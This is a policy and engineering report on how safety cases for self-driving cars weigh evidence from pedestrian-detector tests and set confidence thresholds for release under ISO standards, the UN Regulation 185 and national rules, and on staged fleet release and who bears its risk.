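### Two reports on the same 40 images

The earlier example of 40 wheelchair users is a good test of both approaches. The developer's team reports that the detector found all 40, and an outside laboratory gets the same result when it runs the detector on the same images. Suppose the safety case requires 95% confidence that the detector misses no more than 5% of wheelchair users.

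| How the assessor treats the reports | Belief | Uncertainty | Miss rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only one report | 0.952 | 0.048 | 7.2% |
| Treats both as independent | 0.976 | 0.024 | 3.7% |
| Treats both as the same evidence | 0.952 | 0.048 | 7.2% |

The detector passes only if the assessor counts every image twice. The second report is useful evidence that the developer ran the test honestly, but it provides no new information about wheelchair users. If the assessor treated ten such reports as independent, the limit would fall to 0.75%, still based on the same 40 images.

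The rules in Assurance 2.0 can lead to the same mistake. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, one line of evidence provides 95% confidence in a claim and another provides 90%. If the two are independent, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, and confidence rises to 99.5%, but it stays at 95% if they overlap completely.

Partial overlap is almost as bad. Suppose that 4 percentage points of the doubt in each line come from the same possibility, that the test images are unrepresentative. The combined doubt is then:

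0.04 + (0.01 × 0.06) ÷ 0.96 ≈ 4.1%

That is eight times the doubt calculated under independence. The shared images have the same effect as a weakness shared by several sensors.

Assurance 2.0 at least requires a side claim that the two lines of evidence are independent enough. If they are, together they give 99.5% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply this by their 90% confidence in the side claim and get about 90%. The first line alone gave 95%, so the team could raise its confidence by discarding the second. The rule is cautious, but it gives no credit to either line if the two are not independent enough. If the team could still rely on the first line in that case, its confidence would be 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

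A search for defeaters should catch the simplest version of the problem, in which both reports list the same image files. A reviewer who asks what the reports have in common will find the overlap in minutes. Good records make this more likely. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. It proposes recording the reasons for dismissing each defeater and the assumptions behind it, including beliefs about whether the data are representative. A team that also listed the data set on each card could look for duplicates automatically.

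Other kinds of dependence are much harder to spot. The laboratory might use 40 new images but buy its labels from the same company, which instructs its staff to skip people who are partly hidden. The file names would differ, but both tests would leave out partly hidden wheelchair users, who are harder to detect. A reviewer would have to think to ask about the labelling instructions to find this. *Assurance 2.0* compares the search for defeaters to the search for hazards. Nobody can show that either search has produced a complete list.

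No published study seems to have measured how often reviewers find a flaw like this. Researchers could measure it by planting shared data sets in otherwise sound safety cases and counting how many review teams notice. If each reviewer had a 70% chance of noticing, three independent reviewers would all miss the flaw only 2.7% of the time. But reviewers with the same training may overlook the same things, so their judgements may not be independent either.

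Until someone runs that experiment, it is safer to assume that two results overlap completely unless the team can show where the images, labels and tools for each came from. This would sometimes undervalue good evidence. For example, a laboratory that really had tested 40 different wheelchair users would get no credit for them until it had documented its sources. But that is much less harmful than releasing a car because the same images were counted twice.

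## How much confidence is required before release

None of the main standards and laws sets a minimum level of confidence for letting a car drive itself, so even an assessor who trusted a calculated confidence figure would need to know how high it must be. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of how several companies test automated driving systems, found that developers struggle to define when a car is "safe enough". One participant, who already builds safety arguments in GSN, said that setting the acceptable level of safety at the top of the argument may take ethical, legal and organisational judgement. Participants also saw gaps in the safety arguments for learned systems, and none reported a solution that generally works.

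### What the standards ask for

ISO/PAS 8800:2024 applies most directly to the pedestrian detector, because it covers AI inside road vehicles. It treats development as a cycle. Developers derive safety requirements for the model from those for the vehicle, collect data, train, test and analyse the errors. They use the results to improve the data, the model or the requirements, and repeat the cycle. For example, if the detector misses roadworkers in reflective strips, the team might trace the misses to a lack of such images in the training data, add some, retrain and test again on fresh images.

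Alongside this work, the developers have to maintain a safety argument that the requirements, data, type of model and tests are adequate, and that the car can tolerate the remaining errors. ISO/PAS 8800 sets no pass mark, so they have to justify their own.

Two other documents, ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600, cover the whole automated driving system. ISO/TS 5083 deals with its design, verification and validation. According to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), UL 4600 calls for a safety case built from claims about the vehicle, its infrastructure and the company's processes. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate either. Developers following ISO 21448 should have an acceptance criterion, but Burton and McDermid point out that the standard gives no guidance on choosing a number.

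*Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) proposes a way to judge how well the evidence supports each claim, and a best practice from AVSC (2025), an industry consortium, helps reviewers find gaps and evaluate uncertainties. This guidance should make reviews more consistent, but two companies could follow it, find the same gap and disagree about whether it should stop a release.

All of these documents let the argument vary with the task to some extent, because a wider ODD contains more hazards to cover. None has a scale for how much more evidence an opaque network needs than a simple classifier. The classes in ISO/IEC TR 5469 come closest, but that report sets no requirements.

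Burton and McDermid propose that regulators make manufacturers evaluate "systematic task complexity" before approval. By this they mean how difficult it is to model everything that matters about a function and its surroundings. The evaluation would cover:

- how confidently anyone can specify safe behaviour and tolerable risk
- how much technical uncertainty the system contains
- how well engineers can understand its behaviour, especially in critical situations
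- whether suitable methods exist for assessing it
- whether anyone can monitor it in use and spot rising risk early.

Under such a scheme, a speed-limit warning would need a simpler argument than the city pedestrian detector. The scheme covers the task and the technique well, but data only indirectly, through the description of the ODD. Burton and McDermid expect the results to be relative, so an assessor could say that one function is harder to assure than another, but not that it is too hard to assure. They also exclude end-to-end driving models, which they thought in 2023 needed much more research and public debate. Companies have since built such models, so the proposal does not cover the hardest cases.

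### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two closely related texts on automated driving. Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and it binds those that apply it. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for a wider group, including the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to turn it into law.

Both require a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, calls it the text's "center of gravity". Manufacturers must use it to show that the car is free from unreasonable risk. They also need an audited safety management system, credible test methods and a process for monitoring cars in service. In session records on GlobalAutoRegs' page *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, explains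 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

Under the regulation, a type-approval authority reviews the safety case, while under the template a designated assessor may review it, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley adds that authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. These powers matter because an authority that only reads the safety case sees only the evidence the manufacturer selected.

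The UN texts contain little that is specific to AI. The lawyer Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, describes the approach as technology-neutral, and Sidley found that the draft requires no particular technology and sets no numerical performance limits. A car that runs on hand-written rules therefore faces the same standard as one that runs on a single network. This is fair to pedestrians, because a failure to detect them does the same harm whichever kind of software is used. But the authority still has to work out how much more evidence the network needs, and there is no agreed answer.

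The forum also produced a separate draft resolution on AI in 2023. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, it recommends validating AI systems before deployment and certifying them again if an update significantly modifies a certified function. The second recommendation is hard to apply to a neural network, because retraining it on more examples of wheelchair users can change every weight, and only testing can show whether its response to cyclists has also changed.

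The overall standard is that the car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under a proposed amendment to the accompanying guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they interpret this standard. They could compare the car with a reference driver or assess its behaviour, and the guidance would not favour either approach. If one company showed that its car brakes sooner than a model of an attentive driver, and another showed that its car gives way correctly, both could pass without anyone being able to tell which car is safer.

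Regulation 185 can't come into force before the end of January 2027. An official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than one-fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, which was too early for Regulation 185.

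According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group expects at least two rounds of amendments to the UN regulations, with final proposals due by January 2029. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but does not regard them as "the definitive validation of this technology".

### National rules

| Where | Status in early December 2026 | Safety case |
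|---|---|---|
| European Union | Own regulation since 2022, likely to take in the UN one | Authorities assess the manufacturer's safety concept |
| Great Britain | Draft principles, with the full regime expected in the second half of 2027 | Required through the UN regulation |
| China | Mandatory standard planned for July 2027 | Expected |
| United States | No federal rule in force as of May 2026 | No federal requirement |

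The existing European regulation combines fixed scenarios and tests with a review of the manufacturer's safety concept. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the authority checks whether that concept addresses the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks, and whether simulation results are credible. Burton and McDermid cite the regulation for a target of one hazardous event per 10 million hours. By the 3 ÷ p rule, demonstrating this would take 30 million hours without such an event, or more than eight years for a thousand test cars driving ten hours a day.

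In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a Statement of Safety Principles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) set out a draft in June, and the consultation closed on 9 September. The draft contains ten principles, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The transport secretary must have particular regard to the statement when deciding whether a car can drive itself safely and legally, and must assess each year whether the fleet's performance is consistent with it. The safety case is used earlier, when an approval authority checks the car against the UN regulation.

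The UK government's draft safety principles do not address the car's AI separately. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the government decided that explainability did not need its own principle. A car whose decisions nobody can explain could therefore qualify for release if it drives well enough.

The department considered a stricter standard than the careful and competent driver. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents had supported the careful and competent driver standard and 39% had opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious one. The department kept it because nobody had defined a higher standard that could be measured, and because going beyond the UN rules would probably delay the cars and their benefits. It also considers a careful and competent driver safer than the average driver, since the average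 includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

The proposed way of applying the standard is more doubtful. The draft lists behaviours such as controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. The department reasons that cars showing the behaviours of careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers. An examiner can make that inference about a person, because someone who notices pedestrians throughout a driving test will also notice one in a reflective jacket. A car with a learned detector could drive well for an hour and still miss pedestrians in reflective jackets. Behavioural tests are useful evidence about rules and manners, but evidence about perception is needed too.

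ITS UK, which represents the transport technology industry, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but wants clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. A motor industry trade body objects that the draft does not require competence from the people who repair and recalibrate driverless cars, as Salisbury (2026) reports in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*. This matters for perception because evidence gathered with a properly fitted camera may no longer apply if the camera is badly refitted. In a debate on 25 November, a minister confirmed that the government would monitor the cars once they are in use.

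China told the UN working party in January 2026 that its national rule builds on the UN template and adds more detailed provisions. Li Jun, a professor at Tsinghua University, describes the plan in Sina Auto's *中国工程院院士李骏：自动驾驶安全进入Safety Case时代* (2026). Companies will have to explain why the car is safe within its ODD, what arguments and data support this, what it depends on and what risk remains. The planned standard would also require them to monitor and report on cars after release. Li thinks the main difficulty is recognising unpredictable scenes precisely and completely, and evidence is also weakest for this part of the case.

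American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no authority has to accept a safety case before a car goes on sale. In January 2026, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked for views on the UN template, including possible conflicts with existing American standards. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the template into its regulations. One difficulty is that federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, but someone has to judge whether a safety case is convincing.

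The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aims to replace differing state rules. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes the agency's research on how 81 existing standards apply to unconventional vehicles. That research may help a company certify a car without a steering wheel, but whether the car's software can detect pedestrians is a separate question.

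### How developers decide

Waymo bases release on a readiness review. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company approves a system against set metrics, then monitors the cars on the road to check whether they meet those metrics. According to a later summary in *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), Waymo links each hazard to acceptance criteria, such as avoiding incidents, completing journeys and obeying driving rules. It also checks whether the set of criteria is complete, and uses a "Case Credibility Assessment" to judge whether the arguments and criteria are reasonable. The company treats the criteria as predictions until the cars are in service.

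This is an honest description of what a safety case can do before release. But the predictions can be wrong, as when Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software fix. The company also writes the argument, assesses its credibility and profits from the release. Its staff may be scrupulous, but an outside reviewer has less reason to favor release.

BMW instead works back from a tolerable accident rate to a failure limit, as in the blocked-lane example. This gives reviewers a definite number to challenge. However, Werling and colleagues published only illustrative values, so outsiders can judge the method but not the level of risk BMW accepted.

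The two developers' criteria are set at different levels. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes global criteria, such as a limit on all accidents, from criteria for particular scenarios. It recommends that developers define both, show that the car meets them and keep checking after release. Showing that a car meets global criteria requires data from real operation, so before release developers mostly have to rely on predictions. Scenario criteria are easier to test in advance, but the developer also has to argue that the risk from unlisted scenarios is small.

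### Starting small

Since no argument settles the matter before release, most proposals allow a limited release and ask for more evidence before the next one. Burton and McDermid suggest that developers begin with a set of risk indicators, perhaps based on a similar or less automated system, and state the tolerances and statistical confidence they need. As the cars drive, operators compare the indicators with the predictions, and regulators see a subset of the results. The company can allow more cars, roads or weather conditions if the doubts shrink, but has to restrict the cars again if they grow.

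The paper also describes a two-stage scheme from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government advisory body. Before the first deployment, an authority approves a safety case showing how the car will follow road rules, avoid causing collisions and handle the edges of its ODD. An in-use regulator then compares the accident rate with a target. If one manufacturer exceeds the target, the regulator works with that company. If every make has the same problem, the regulator considers whether the rules are at fault. This is a sensible way to tell a bad product from a bad specification, but it works only after accidents have happened.

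A fleet's driving record can be used to set how fast it expands. After n kilometres without a serious crash, the crash rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n per kilometre, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the fleet would cause about three serious crashes in the next n kilometres. A company that doubles its total distance at every stage could go from a million kilometres to a billion in ten stages. If a regulator allowed only one expected crash per stage, assuming the same 3 ÷ n rate, each stage could add only a third to the total distance, and the expansion would take about 24 stages.

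This calculation works only while the conditions stay the same. For a new type of road, a company needs a new safety argument and has to start again with a few cars, even if it has thousands elsewhere.

The acceptable rate of hazardous events may also have to change as the fleet grows. At one event per 10 million hours, 1,000 cars that each drive 3,000 hours a year would have about one event every three years, while 10 million such cars would have 3,000 a year. The risk to a person crossing one car's path is the same in both cases, but Burton and McDermid expect society's tolerance to change, and the targets to change with it.

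### Who carries the risk

The main objection to staged release is that it uses the public to complete the safety case. People crossing in front of a driverless car, unlike its passengers, have not agreed to help find its weaknesses. The company gains the knowledge and much of the profit, while the harm falls on people who happen to be on the street in the early months. The changes Uber made after the death in Tempe, for example, could not benefit the woman who was killed.

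One reply is that people already accept this kind of risk from learner drivers and that, as Slotkin argues, people are also harmed while release is delayed. The Department for Transport similarly says that a stricter standard would delay the safety benefits. It cites human error as a factor in 88% of recorded British collisions in 2020. Automated cars would not necessarily prevent 88% of collisions, because they make mistakes of their own, and the department accepts that some collisions will remain.

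This reply depends on the early cars being at least roughly as safe as human drivers, which the company has yet to show. Releasing the cars in stages limits the harm if they are not, though it does not make that harm acceptable to the people injured. Suppose the safety case is badly wrong and the cars have three times as many serious crashes per kilometre as the human drivers in Waymo's comparison. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 kilometres a year, would cause about 1.3 extra serious crashes a year, while a fleet of 10,000 would cause about 130.

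That protection depends on someone being able and willing to stop the expansion. The UN rules give approval authorities monitoring data, and Britain plans a regulator that can enforce compliance once vehicles are in use. The United States has no federal rule, so authorities there mostly intervene after the cars are on the road, through recalls or state restrictions such as California's freeway ban on Waymo.

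Expanding a fleet in stages based on its average crash rate also distributes risk unfairly. The fleet might pass every stage even if its detector is poor at recognising wheelchair users, who would then bear a disproportionate share of the risk each time the company added cars. Regulators could prevent this by requiring separate evidence for such groups before each expansion. If the first few hundred cars encountered too few wheelchair users to provide that evidence, the company could pay for closed-track tests with volunteers.
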